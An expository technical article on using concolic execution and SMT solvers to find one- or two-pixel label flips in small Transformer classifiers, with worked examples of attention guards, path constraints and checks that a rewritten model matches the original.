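# Finding adversarial inputs for Transformer classifiers with concolic execution and SMT solving

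## What the method searches for and the techniques it combines

A neural-network classifier assigns a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small changes to those numbers, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make the network switch to another class. Concolic testing, a technique from software engineering, is one way to search for such changes. Testers use it to reach parts of a program that their ordinary test inputs miss. They run the program on an actual input and record a formula for each intermediate number that expresses it in terms of the input. A solver then uses the formulas to compute a new input that takes a different route through the code. The word "concolic" combines "concrete" (the actual numbers) and "symbolic" (the formulas).

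*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies concolic testing to Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. The three Transformers in the paper's revised version are tiny by comparison, with between roughly 108,000 and 397,000 parameters. That revision was in circulation by June 2026 and differs from the first version of September 2025 in its experiments, so any figure cited from the paper needs to specify the version.

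### Seeds, budgets and label flips

The search starts from a seed input, x₀. The classifier computes one score per class, and its label for x₀ is the class with the highest score. The tester wants a second input x′ that stays within some permitted change of x₀ and satisfies

label(x′) ≠ label(x₀).

A label flip occurs when the model gives the changed input a different label from the one it gave the original, whether or not the original label was correct. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example more strictly, requiring that a human and the network agree on the original input and that the human still sees the same class in the changed one. For example, if a network labels a picture of a frog "deer", and changing one number makes it answer "frog", that is a label flip even though the new answer is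 correct.

The permitted change is commonly measured by L0 or L∞ distance. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of values that differ, and the L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With an L0 limit of 1, any one value may change to anything between 0 and 1 while the rest stay fixed. With an L∞ limit of 1/255, which is one brightness step, all 3,072 values may change at once, but each by no more than about 0.004. The first limit allows inputs on 3,072 line segments that cross at the seed, while the second allows inputs in a tiny box around it. Neither set contains the other, so a network can withstand one kind of change and fail under the other.

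Hong and colleagues use L0 budgets of one or two, meaning the solver may change at most one or two input numbers. The numbers it may change are called symbolic coordinates, and the rest keep their seed values. The paper calls a one-coordinate budget "one-pixel", which is slightly misleading for colour images, since a colour pixel has three numbers and the revised version lets the solver change only one.

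The L0 budgets are kept this small because every symbolic coordinate is an unknown in the solver's formulas, which are already long because they accumulate the arithmetic of the whole network. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, warned that even one unknown can strain a modern solver. An L∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 image would make all 3,072 input values unknowns.

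### Self-attention in brief

A Transformer works on tokens, which are short lists of numbers. In text, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In the revised version's single-layer image model, each of the 1,024 pixels is a token of three numbers. Transformers differ from older networks in using self-attention, which makes the output for each token depend on all the other tokens.

The network first computes three new lists from every token, using weights and offsets that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. If X is the matrix with one token per row, the queries are Q = XW_Q + B_Q, and the keys K and values V have the same form with their own weights. The network then computes a score for each pair of tokens t and u by multiplying the query of t with the key of u, entry by entry, and adding up:

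S[t,u] = Σⱼ Q[t,j] · K[u,j] / √d,

where d is the length of a key. Next comes the softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row, so that the scores 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token t is the weighted sum of all the values. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side and combines their results, and the last layers of a classifier turn everything into class scores.

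A change to one input number therefore alters the query, key and value of its token. This changes a whole row and a whole column of scores and, through the softmax, can affect the output of every token. Concolic testing depends on conditional branches, which the formulas above don't contain. In Hong and colleagues' attention code, most of the branches come from a loop in the softmax that finds the largest score in each row. The program subtracts this maximum from the scores before exponentiating them, to avoid overflow.

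### Concolic execution on three lines of code

A small program shows the mechanism:

```
y = 2*x + 1
if y > 10: y = y - 10
if y > 4: print("alarm")
```

Run it on x = 1. The tester stores y as a concolic value, a pair of the current number and its formula: (3, 2x + 1). The program has two guards, that is, true-or-false tests that decide which branch runs next. Both come out false here, since 3 exceeds neither 10 nor 4, and the program ends without an alarm. The tester, however, now holds both guards as formulas in x. It can look for an input that behaves as before at the first guard and differently at the second:

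2x + 1 ≤ 10 and 2x + 1 > 4.

Any x above 1.5 and up to 4.5 will do. Say the solver returns x = 2. The program runs again, y is 5, and the alarm goes off.

The formula above is a path constraint, which combines the outcomes of the guards passed so far with the opposite outcome for the next guard. The first run also produced a shorter one, 2x + 1 > 10, which reverses the outcome of the first guard and so has no earlier guards to include. It is still in the worklist, the collection of path constraints not yet sent to the solver. Solving it might give x = 5. On that input y becomes 11 and then 1, its formula is now 2x − 9, and the second guard is false again, so the run adds the path constraint (2x + 1 > 10 and 2x − 9 > 4). If the solver returns x = 7 for that constraint, the four runs together cover all four paths.

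The solver in this loop is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. It returns one of three results. "Satisfiable" comes with a solution, such as x = 2. "Unsatisfiable" means that no solution exists. For example, the first path constraint above would be unsatisfiable if the second guard were y > 12, because it would require a number that is at most 10 and also greater than 12. "Unknown" means that the solver ran out of time or reached arithmetic that its procedures cannot settle. The tester can discard an unsatisfiable path constraint, but an unknown one may still have a solution that gives the input the tester is looking for.

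To search for a label flip, the tester replaces the three lines with the classifier and x with a symbolic coordinate. After each run, it compares the label with the seed's label instead of waiting for an alarm. In Hong and colleagues' method, the solver only looks for an input that reaches a different branch, so the label may stay the same. If it does, the tester takes the next path constraint from the worklist and tries again.

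### Testing and certification

The method is a form of testing because it looks for one failure, whereas certification tries to rule out all failures. The property in question is local robustness, which Huang and colleagues define as every input in a given region around the seed receiving the same label. A single label change inside the region disproves the property, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, however many searches are run. A certifier is a tool that tries to prove the property, and Huang and colleagues distinguish verification from both testing and adversarial attack by its provable guarantee. The verification problem is NP-hard even for simple conditions on inputs and outputs, and in their 2018 survey, exact methods could handle only small networks. Because testing doesn't require a proof, it can handle larger models.

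All but toy models have too many paths for a concolic tester to visit them all. Thirty two-way guards already allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Even if the tester visited every path, testing one input on each would not certify the model, because inputs on the same path can have different labels, as work on neural networks showed early on.

### From C programs to neural networks

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, trace the technique to two tools from 2005, DART by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, and CUTE, a tester for C code by Sen, Marinov and Agha. DART stands for "directed automated random testing", and the word "concolic" comes from CUTE. Both tools address weaknesses in random testing and purely symbolic analysis. Random inputs are quick to run but rarely reach the one path that contains a bug, while symbolic analysis can target that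 path but slows down as the formulas grow. Concolic testing explores the program with fast concrete runs and calls the solver for one chosen path at a time.

This approach was hard to apply to neural networks because they contain few explicit if-statements. However, most networks in 2018 used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which acts like one. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are active (positive), everything the network computes up to its class scores is a linear function of the input, and linear problems are easy to solve. Two groups independently made use of this that year, with quite different goals.

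Sun and colleagues built DeepConcolic to generate tests that increase coverage. Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise, for instance the share of statements that ran at least once. Pei and colleagues introduced a version for networks in *DeepXplore* (2017), called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. They did so because line coverage is nearly useless for a network, which runs much the same lines of code whatever the input. Neuron coverage can at least distinguish between test sets, since even a large one may leave many neurons inactive. On three networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, all 10,000 test images together reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

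DeepConcolic starts from a single image and tries to build a test suite in which at least one test activates each hidden neuron. In each round, the tool runs its existing tests and picks the pair of test and inactive neuron that is closest to success, meaning the neuron's sum is nearest to turning positive after an adjustment for the typical size of values in its layer. It then computes a new image that activates this neuron. For L∞ distances, it uses linear programming to find the image closest to the old one that switches the chosen neuron and leaves all neurons in earlier layers as they were. For L0 distances, it uses a different optimisation method. If the new image is near enough to a known image, the tool adds it to the test suite. The tool checks only at the end which collected images have a different label from their nearest known neighbour, so label changes do not guide the search.

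DeepConcolic activated 97.60% of the neurons of an MNIST network under the L∞ distance and 95.91% under L0, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore, though DeepXplore finished in seconds and DeepConcolic had a time limit of twelve hours. Adversarial examples made up 13.93% of the L∞ test suite and 0.53% of the L0 suite, a 26-fold difference despite almost the same coverage. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, with 0.79% under L∞ and 5.59% under L0. The L∞ and L0 runs used different search methods and different distance limits (0.3 and 100 pixels), so this is not a controlled comparison, but the coverage figures alone did not show which suite contained more adversarial examples.

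Gopinath and colleagues went straight for the label. Their tool, DeepCheck, rewrites a ReLU network as an ordinary program with one if-statement per neuron, runs it on an image, makes one or two pixels symbolic and builds a formula with three parts:

- every guard has the same outcome as on the seed,
- some other class has the highest score,
- the symbolic pixels stay within the range of legal values.

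Z3, a widely used SMT solver, then searches for pixel values that satisfy all three. DeepCheck keeps the seed's path and includes the label change in the formula, whereas DART and its successors negate a guard and run the program to find the outcome.

DeepCheck's experiments used a small MNIST network with 92% accuracy and ten images, one per digit. MNIST images are grey, so each pixel is one number. Every image had at least one pixel that could flip the label on its own. The 2, the 3 and the 6 had exactly one each among 784, while the 7 had 47. Checking the pixels of the 3 in order from the top left corner took 346 attempts to find the one that worked. DeepCheck also ranks pixels by importance, and its best ranking multiplies a pixel's value by its coefficient in the score of the predicted class. With that ranking, the tool needed at most 21 attempts on any of the ten images. For two-pixel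 changes, it tried the 741 pairs among the 39 top-ranked pixels, and between 48 and 651 of them worked, depending on the digit. Ten images and one small network prove little about networks in general, but the experiments showed that solving for one or two input numbers was feasible and that choosing well which pixels to try first reduced the number of attempts.

### Why coverage is a poor guide to label flips

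DeepCheck's results also provide an argument against neuron coverage, though Gopinath and colleagues do not make it. All the inputs it found that flip the label leave every neuron in the state it had on the seed. Adding these inputs to a test suite that already contains the seed therefore does not raise neuron coverage, as Sun and colleagues define it, and a tester that kept only inputs that raise coverage would discard them all.

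Coverage can also increase without changing the label. A neuron counts as covered once any input activates it, even if it has no noticeable effect on the class scores. The label depends on which score is highest, and many neurons can activate without changing that.

Larger comparisons give similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and collected several more results of this kind. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the error rate on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage test suites to the way testers had generated them, with methods already aimed at adversarial inputs. That may well explain much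 of the early enthusiasm for coverage. Yan and colleagues (2024) controlled for another confounder, test suite size, by comparing suites of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Neuron-based coverage did not track the proportion.

In the same experiment by Yan and colleagues, surprise coverage, which reflects how unusual an input is compared with the training data, did correlate with errors. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in a test suite, at least while that number was small, so it does measure some kind of variety, but it has little to do with how close an input is to a change of label.

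### PyCT and the step to attention

Both 2018 tools depend on the network becoming linear once the active neurons are known. Attention does not become linear in this way, because a score is the product of a query and a key. When both depend on the same symbolic coordinate, the formula contains the square of that coordinate. A tester for Transformers therefore needs a solver that can handle such terms and a way of recording formulas that does not assume ReLU.

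The recording came from PyCT, a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs that Chen and colleagues presented in 2021. PyCT replaces Python's basic data types with objects that hold both a number and a formula, and it redefines their operations to update both. If a variable holds (2, x + 1) and the program adds 3, the result is (5, x + 4). The program under test needs no changes if it uses only basic Python. Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) extended PyCT to neural networks. According to Hong and colleagues, this extension also handles sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions that DeepConcolic does not support. They also say that concolic testers before their own had not gone beyond fully connected and convolutional networks.

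Hong and colleagues rewrote multi-head attention, including softmax, in plain Python that PyCT can follow, producing what they believe is the first concolic tester built for Transformers. They also changed the order in which the tester works through its worklist. Reaching a new branch does not guarantee a new label, just as activating a new neuron does not, so the tester first solves the path constraints whose guards belong to neurons with high SHAP influence. This influence estimates how much a neuron's value contributes to the model's outputs, measured against a set of background inputs. The revised version compares this order with first-in, first-out (FIFO) order, and compares the whole tool with a search that uses only the model's outputs.

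## Rewriting the Transformer so that its computation can be tracked

PyCT can follow a computation only while Python itself carries it out, one number at a time. Its concolic values build their formulas by overriding Python's arithmetic operations. PyCT tracks branches in a similar way, as Chen, Hong and Yu explain in *ConcoLixir* (2026). To run an if-statement, Python converts the condition to true or false by calling its `__bool__` method. PyCT's version records the guard and then returns the answer, so the program continues as usual.

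Hong and colleagues started from Transformers in Keras, a Python library for building neural networks. Python does very little of a Keras model's arithmetic. Keras commonly runs on TensorFlow, whose Python functions pass their work to compiled C code. *ConFL* (2023), a tool that searches TensorFlow for vulnerabilities, includes a modified Python interpreter just to detect which functions do this, since several of them can reach the C code through the same entry point. The compiled code works on tensors, which are arrays of machine numbers that cannot hold formulas, and its comparisons never call `__bool__`. PyCT has no access to the steps within a matrix multiplication, because the whole operation is a single call to compiled code.

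The solution is to rewrite the model in a form that the tool can track. *NEUROSPF* (2021) translates a Keras model into Java, with arrays for the weights and offsets, so that an existing symbolic execution tool for Java can analyse it. Hong and colleagues rewrite the Transformer in Python with lists, loops, ordinary if-statements and arithmetic on single numbers, keeping the learned weights unchanged.

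### Attention with lists and loops

In *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) had already extended PyCT to decimal numbers and to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers. Support for multi-head attention was still missing, so Hong and colleagues broke the operation down into five steps.

The first step computes the queries, keys and values. Take a layer with h heads, tokens of n numbers each and keys of length d. The query weights W_Q are a nested list of n × h × d numbers, and the offsets B_Q a list of h × d. For head i, token t and position j,

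Q[i,t,j] = Σₖ X[t,k] · W_Q[k,i,j] + B_Q[i,j],

and the formulas for K and V are the same with their own weights. For a single head, the code needs three nested loops:

```
def project(X, W, B):
    result = []
    for t in range(len(X)):
        row = []
        for j in range(len(B)):
            total = B[j]
            for k in range(len(X[t])):
                total = total + X[t][k] * W[k][j]
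            row.append(total)
        result.append(row)
    return result
```

The function contains nothing specific to concolic testing, and the same lines work for ordinary numbers and concolic values.

The second step computes the scaled scores S[i,t,u] from the queries and keys of each head i, again with plain loops.

The third step is the softmax. It begins by finding the row maximum, the largest score in a row:

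```
def row_max(scores, t):
    current = scores[t][0]
    for u in range(1, len(scores[t])):
        if scores[t][u] > current:
            current = scores[t][u]
    return current
```

Writing m[i,t] for this maximum, the attention weights are

P[i,t,u] = exp(S[i,t,u] − m[i,t]) / Σ_w exp(S[i,t,w] − m[i,t]).

Python's exponential function, `math.exp`, is compiled code that works on plain numbers, so Hong and colleagues pass it the current value of S − m without its formula. This shortcut affects every later step of the computation.

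The fourth step forms the weighted sum of the values, and the fifth combines the heads through one more set of learned weights, the output projection:

A[i,t,j] = Σᵤ P[i,t,u] · V[i,u,j],

Y[t,ℓ] = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i,t,j] · W_O[i,j,ℓ] + B_O[ℓ].

The result Y has the same shape as the input X, one list of n numbers per token, so the next layer can use Y as its input.

Keeping the formulas readable slows the computation. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. The single-layer image model in the revised version has 1,024 tokens, so each head has 1,048,576 scores, and Python runs an inner loop for each one. TensorFlow would compute them all in one compiled call. This is one reason the approach suits small models, even before any solving begins.

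### A model with two tokens

Hong and colleagues illustrate the method with a Transformer small enough to work through by hand. Its input is two tokens of one number each, with seed values 2 and 1. The first number is the symbolic coordinate, so its concolic value is (2, v), and the second stays at 1. There is one head, and queries, keys and values each have two entries. The weights and offsets are

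- W_Q = (1, 1) and B_Q = (1, 1),
- W_K = (2, 1) and B_K = (2, 1),
- W_V = (1, 2) and B_V = (1, 2).

Each entry is the token's number times a weight plus an offset. For the first token, the query is (v + 1, v + 1), the key is (2v + 2, v + 1) and the value is (v + 1, 2v + 2). For the second token, the same calculation with 1 in place of v gives the query (2, 2), the key (4, 2) and the value (2, 4). In matrix form, with one row per token:

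```
Q = [ v+1   v+1 ]    K = [ 2v+2   v+1 ]    V = [ v+1   2v+2 ]
    [ 2     2   ]        [ 4      2   ]        [ 2     4    ]
```

Since keys have length 2, the divisor in every score is √2. The score of the first token with itself is

S[0,0] = ((v+1)(2v+2) + (v+1)(v+1)) / √2 = 3(v+1)² / √2.

The remaining scores are

S[0,1] = (4(v+1) + 2(v+1)) / √2 = 6(v+1) / √2,

S[1,0] = (2(2v+2) + 2(v+1)) / √2 = 6(v+1) / √2,

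S[1,1] = (8 + 4) / √2 = 12 / √2.

Only S[0,0] contains the square of v, and S[1,1] does not contain v. The two mixed scores, S[0,1] and S[1,0], are equal with these weights, but they need not be in general.

At the seed value v = 2, the scores are 27/√2 and 18/√2 in the first row and 18/√2 and 12/√2 in the second, or about 19.1, 12.7, 12.7 and 8.5. The row-maximum loop starts each row with the first entry and makes one comparison. PyCT records both comparisons, because each has at least one side that depends on v. With the common factor 1/√2 left out, they are:

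| Row | Guard in the code | Formula | At v = 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S[0,1] > S[0,0] | 6(v+1) > 3(v+1)² | 18 > 27 | false |
| 1 | S[1,1] > S[1,0] | 12 > 6(v+1) | 12 > 18 | false |

In both rows the first entry remains the maximum. The worklist now holds two path constraints. One asks for the opposite outcome in row 0:

6(v+1) > 3(v+1)².

The other keeps the outcome in row 0 and reverses the one in row 1:

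6(v+1) ≤ 3(v+1)² and 12 > 6(v+1).

Hong and colleagues' example shows only the second half of this path constraint, although they state that PyCT stores each negated guard with the guards before it.

The rest of the attention block runs without recording anything more. Subtracting each row's maximum leaves 0 and −9/√2 in the first row and 0 and −6/√2 in the second. After exponentiation and division, the first token's weights are about 0.998 on itself and 0.002 on the second token, and the second token's weights are about 0.986 on the first and 0.014 on itself. At v = 2 the values are (3, 6) and (2, 4), so the weighted sums are roughly (3.00, 6.00) and (2.99, 5.97).

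### Where the guards come from and how many there are

The `>` in `row_max` is the only source of guards in the attention block's five steps. The projections, the scores, the weighted sum and the output projection only add, multiply and divide. Their `for` loops run over list lengths, which are ordinary integers that don't depend on v. The exponentials receive plain numbers. Hong and colleagues confirm in their appendix that PyCT registers guards in attention only at the `>` in `row_max`.

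The same loop determines the number of guards in a larger model. The counts below are calculated, not measured, and assume nonzero weights that do not cancel, so that v appears wherever it can.

Take L tokens and let the symbolic coordinate belong to token s in the first layer. Then v appears only in row s and column s of the score matrix, which makes 2L − 1 scores out of L². Each row needs L − 1 comparisons, and how many of them become guards depends on the row:

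- In row s every score contains v, so all L − 1 comparisons are guards.
- In each of the other L − 1 rows, only the entry in column s contains v. It takes part in at least one comparison. If it loses, the running maximum is an ordinary number again and PyCT records no more guards in that row. If it wins, the variable `current` holds its formula, and every later comparison is a guard until a larger score replaces it. A row of this kind therefore adds between 1 and L − 1 guards.

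The total per head is at least (L − 1) + (L − 1) = 2(L − 1) and at most (L − 1) + (L − 1)² = L(L − 1). For the toy model with two tokens, both bounds equal 2. For 1,024 tokens, the minimum is 2,046 and the maximum is 1,047,552.

The number of guards a pixel produces within this range depends partly on its position. The loop reaches the last token at the end of each row, so a change there always produces exactly 2,046 guards per head. The maximum requires a change to the first or second token, and that token must also have the largest score in every other row. For the 513th token, halfway through the image, the limit is 524,799. These limits come from the loop's order, not from what the picture shows. If the loop ran from right to left, the first and last pixels would swap roles, but the network would compute the same function. The guards therefore depend on the translation as well as the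 model, and two correct translations can give the solver different path constraints.

In later layers, every token depends on v, because each token's output from the first attention layer includes a share of token s's value. The second attention stage of the revised version's two-layer model has 16 tokens of eight numbers each. All 256 scores contain v, so every comparison is a guard, and each head has exactly 16 × 15 = 240 guards. That is far fewer than in the first layer, but the formulas are harder. If the first layer reads 1,024 pixel tokens, 2,047 of its scores depend on v, and all of them are linear except the score of token s with itself, which contains v². In the second layer, every score multiplies a query that depends on v by a key that depends on v. The path constraints are also longer, since with 1,024 pixel tokens every second-layer guard comes after at least 2,046 others.

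Layers outside the attention block can also add guards. A ReLU neuron adds one if its sum depends on v. The code that computes a smooth activation function often has branches too. Yu and colleagues give the example of a small recurrent network, an older type that reads its input one step at a time, in which one input number has the concolic value (−0.8, x). At one neuron the sum is (0.948, 1.028 + 0.1x). Their code for the smooth function tanh first tests whether this sum equals 0, whether it is at least 3 and whether it is at most −3. It then calls a hand-written exponential function that tests whether the sum is below 0, whether it is above 1, and whether the exponential lies between two straight lines. This one neuron therefore adds six guards, more than the whole attention block of the toy Transformer.

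### Losing the formula without an error

The rewritten model has to avoid every operation that PyCT can't track, and a programmer who misses one gets no warning. Chen and colleagues call the problem symbolic downgrading: an external function accepts a concolic value, uses only the concrete part and returns an ordinary Python value. *Dynamic Concolication for Automatic Unit Testing of Python Libraries* (Chiang, Hong and Yu) gives the example of a login function that hashes a password with Python's `hashlib` and compares the result with a stored hash. The hash function returns an ordinary string, so PyCT can't track how the comparison depends on the password. The program doesn't crash, because PyCT falls back to concrete values so that execution can continue.

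For ordinary software, this means that some branches remain untested. In a search for label flips, it can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose someone speeds up the toy model by computing its scores with a compiled library that returns ordinary numbers. The four scores and the predicted class are still correct, but the comparison in row 0 now involves two plain numbers, 12.7 and 19.1, so PyCT records nothing. The worklist is empty after the first run, and the search ends without a label flip, just as it would if it had tried every path constraint and found none.

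Partial loss can be harder to notice. Suppose the formulas disappear only from the keys. The first token's key becomes the plain pair (6, 3), while its query is still (v + 1, v + 1), so PyCT computes

S[0,0] = (6(v+1) + 3(v+1)) / √2 = 9(v+1) / √2.

At v = 2 this is 27/√2, as before, but for almost every other v it is wrong. The guard in row 0 becomes 6(v+1) > 9(v+1), and the solver might return v = −2. On that input the real scores are S[0,1] = −6/√2 and S[0,0] = 3/√2, so the guard is false and the program does not take the branch that the input was meant to reach, which is called a divergence. The guard in row 1 has disappeared, because S[1,0] is now the plain number 18/√2.

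Two approaches partly work around the problem in ordinary Python programs. Chiang and colleagues' tool watches which functions a program calls and tests them separately, replacing their arguments with new symbolic values. Chen and colleagues ask a language model for inputs that might get past an obstacle, then run PyCT on those inputs. On 75 functions from two Python libraries, this raised the average share of lines executed by 17.0 percentage points over PyCT alone, though the gain also includes cases where the solver failed or the search had stalled. Neither approach restores the lost formula, so rewriting the code remains the direct solution for a Transformer. Even if a solver finds a useful argument for a function deep inside the network, it can't determine which pixel value would produce that argument.

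Counting the guards is a quick way to check for lost formulas. If the first attention layer of a model with 1,024 tokens records fewer than 2,046 guards per head for one symbolic coordinate, either some formulas are missing or some weights are zero. In the toy model with damaged keys, PyCT would record one guard where there should be two. A sufficient count doesn't prove that the formulas are right, so it makes sense to test them directly too. The tester can insert a second value into each score's formula and compare the result with a fresh run on that value. The damaged formula for S[0,0] passes at v = 2, but at v = 3 it gives 36/√2 where a real run gives 48/√2. This comparison works only up to the scores, because the formulas after the exponentials are incomplete by design.

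### Comparing the translation with the original

Even if PyCT tracks every formula correctly, the Python code may compute something slightly different from the Keras model. A programmer can forget an offset, apply the wrong activation function or read the weights in the wrong order. If the number of heads equals the key length, swapping these two dimensions misplaces the weights without changing the shape of the lists, so Python raises no error.

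Hong and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that they have not separately measured whether the translated model is equivalent to the original. To compensate, they run the original model on every candidate and count a label flip only if it happens there. This rules out false successes but doesn't show what the search missed. If the translation is slightly off, the solver explores the paths of a slightly different network, so it may propose inputs that flip the label only in the translation, or never propose the ones that flip it in the original. A poor translation would therefore lower the success rate, and the failed searches would look like evidence of robustness.

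Comparing only the predicted labels of the two programs is a weak test, because many errors leave most labels unchanged. Comparing guard outcomes can miss errors too. If the toy translation omitted the division by √2, neither guard's outcome would change for any v, since dividing both sides by a positive number doesn't change which is larger. But the attention weights would change. At v = 2, the second token's weight for itself would drop from about 0.014 to 0.002.

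A stronger check compares the two programs layer by layer on ordinary inputs, with no symbolic coordinate. *NEUROSPF* generates code that can also run without symbolic execution, which is just what such a check needs. For the Transformer, it could go as follows:

1. Run the Keras model on an input and save the output of every layer.
2. Give each translated layer the saved output of the layer before it, and note the largest difference between its output and the saved one. Each layer starts from correct numbers, so an early error can't spread and the faulty layer stands out.
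3. Run the whole translation from input to class scores, to see how far small differences add up.
4. If an attention layer is at fault, compare its queries, keys, values, scores and weights separately.

The solver will produce inputs in which one number is far from its seed value, and these may take branches that the unmodified seeds never reach. The test set should therefore include seeds with the symbolic coordinate set to 0, 1 and several values in between.

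The two programs will rarely give exactly the same output, even when the translation is correct. Keras uses 32-bit numbers by default, while Python's floats have 64 bits. The 32-bit format has 23 bits for a number's digits and the 64-bit format has 52, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart in 32-bit and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart in 64-bit. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that neither format can represent even 0.1 exactly, and that the resulting rounding errors can make verification unreliable. The order in which a program adds the terms of a long sum also affects the last digits of the result.

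Yu and colleagues' recurrent network probably contains an example of such a rounding error. The solver's first answer is x = −10.28, which makes the neuron's sum, 1.028 + 0.1x, equal to 0. Its tanh should then be 0, but the paper gives 2.22, which is impossible because tanh never exceeds 1. The resulting class probabilities, 0.552 and 0.448, fit an output of 0. The program most likely printed 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between 1 and the next 64-bit floating-point number, and the paper omitted the exponent. An equivalence check that required exact agreement would report a difference of this size as an error.

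The check therefore needs a tolerance, which the tester can base on the class scores. Suppose no class score in the translation differs from the original by more than ε. If the highest original score is more than 2ε above the second highest, both programs must give the same label, because each score can shift by at most ε. With ε = 0.00001, the labels can differ only for inputs whose top two scores are within 0.00002 of each other. To separate rounding from real mistakes, the tester can also run the Keras model with 64-bit numbers. Differences due to rounding should then nearly disappear, while a missing offset or a swapped dimension will produce the same error as before.

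## Limiting the perturbation and solving the path constraints

A path constraint describes only a route through the program, so the solver may return an input that is useless to the tester, such as a pixel with negative brightness. In Yu and colleagues' recurrent example, the solver moved the symbolic coordinate from −0.8 to −10.28 because nothing in the formula ruled that out.

The revised version of Hong and colleagues' paper prevents this by joining a perturbation formula, Γ, to every path constraint. If C is the set of symbolic coordinates, Γ requires

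xᵢ = x₀,ᵢ for every coordinate i outside C, and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i in C.

PyCT runs the fixed coordinates as plain numbers, so they never enter the formulas as unknowns, and their equations add no work for the solver. With a one-coordinate budget, Γ reduces to 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. A tester who wants smaller changes can add v₀ − ε ≤ v ≤ v₀ + ε, where v₀ is the seed value. These conditions are linear and don't make the problem harder.

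The bounds allow any real number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels, the multiples of 1/255. A solution such as 0.5 falls between two levels, and rounding it may undo the label flip. If all solutions lie in an interval narrower than 1/255, that interval may not contain a level. Requiring v = k/255 with a whole number k would ensure that any solution can be stored, but would make the problem harder for the solver. With one coordinate, it is simpler to run the model on the two nearest levels and check whether either flips the label.

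### Choosing the symbolic coordinate

The tester has to choose C before the search begins. Yu and colleagues describe two methods, picking coordinates at random and picking those with the highest SHAP values for the predicted class. Hong and colleagues also use SHAP. The idea is that the label is most likely to change if the solver can alter the coordinates that contribute most to it.

This saves a lot of time but leaves most of the perturbation budget unsearched. With a limit of one changed value, the search on a CIFAR-10 image covers only one of the 3,072 permitted line segments. On some images, even DeepCheck's best ranking did not put a working pixel first, so a tester that stopped after the top-ranked pixel would have reported a failure.

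SHAP also measures something slightly different from what the search needs, because it estimates the contribution of a coordinate's current value, while the solver can choose another value. In a linear model, the SHAP value of input i is its weight times (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the average over the background inputs. Suppose pixel A has weight 10, value 0.5 and average 0.5, while pixel B has weight 1, value 1 and average 0. A's SHAP value is 0 and B's is 1, so the tester picks B. But setting A to 0 lowers the score by 5, while setting B to 0 lowers it by only 1. A Transformer is not linear, but its input can also contain a pixel that is near its average and would have a large effect if it changed.

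When two pixels can change, the best pair may not be the two pixels that work best individually, because one may matter only when the other changes too.

The tester can always try again with the next coordinate on the list, but the time each search takes limits how many it can try. One experiment in the revised version allows 1,800 seconds per attack. At that rate, trying all 3,072 coordinates of one CIFAR-10 image could take 64 days.

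### Solving the toy guards by hand

The two-token model from the previous section left two path constraints in the worklist. The first asks for the opposite outcome in row 0:

6(v+1) > 3(v+1)².

Dividing by 3 and moving everything to one side gives (v+1)² − 2(v+1) < 0, which factors into (v+1)(v−1) < 0, or v² < 1. Any v strictly between −1 and 1 satisfies it.

The other path constraint keeps the outcome in row 0 and reverses the one in row 1:

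6(v+1) ≤ 3(v+1)² and 12 > 6(v+1).

Its first half is the negation of the condition just solved, v² ≥ 1, so v ≤ −1 or v ≥ 1. Its second half simplifies to v < 1. Both hold only when v ≤ −1, and the solver may return v = −3, the value in Hong and colleagues' example. With v = −3, the scores (leaving out the factor 1/√2) are 12 and −12 in the first row and −12 and 12 in the second. The guard in row 0 is still false and the guard in row 1 is now true, as intended.

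Without the half about row 0, v = 0 would also be a solution, but that input makes the guard in row 0 true as well, so the program takes a different path.

Suppose the perturbation formula limits v to the range 0 to 3. The first path constraint still has solutions, 0 ≤ v < 1, but the second has none. If the solver returns v = 0.5 for the first, both guards are true in the new run. The tester then adds one more path constraint, which keeps row 0's guard true and makes row 1's false again. This requires both v < 1 and v ≥ 1, so it is unsatisfiable. The worklist is empty after two runs, and the tester has visited every path that the bounds allow.

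### What one unknown looks like to the solver

The toy guards are typical of the first attention layer. With one symbolic coordinate, every query, key and value is linear in v, so a score contains at most v². A guard compares two scores, and it always simplifies to

av² + bv + c > 0

or the same with ≤. Such a condition changes between true and false at no more than two values of v. Its solutions form an interval, two separate half-lines, the whole line or nothing at all. A path constraint with 2,046 guards, the minimum for one head over 1,024 tokens, therefore has at most 4,092 boundary points. To solve it, a program only needs to find these with the school formula for quadratic equations, sort them, and test the points and the gaps between them.

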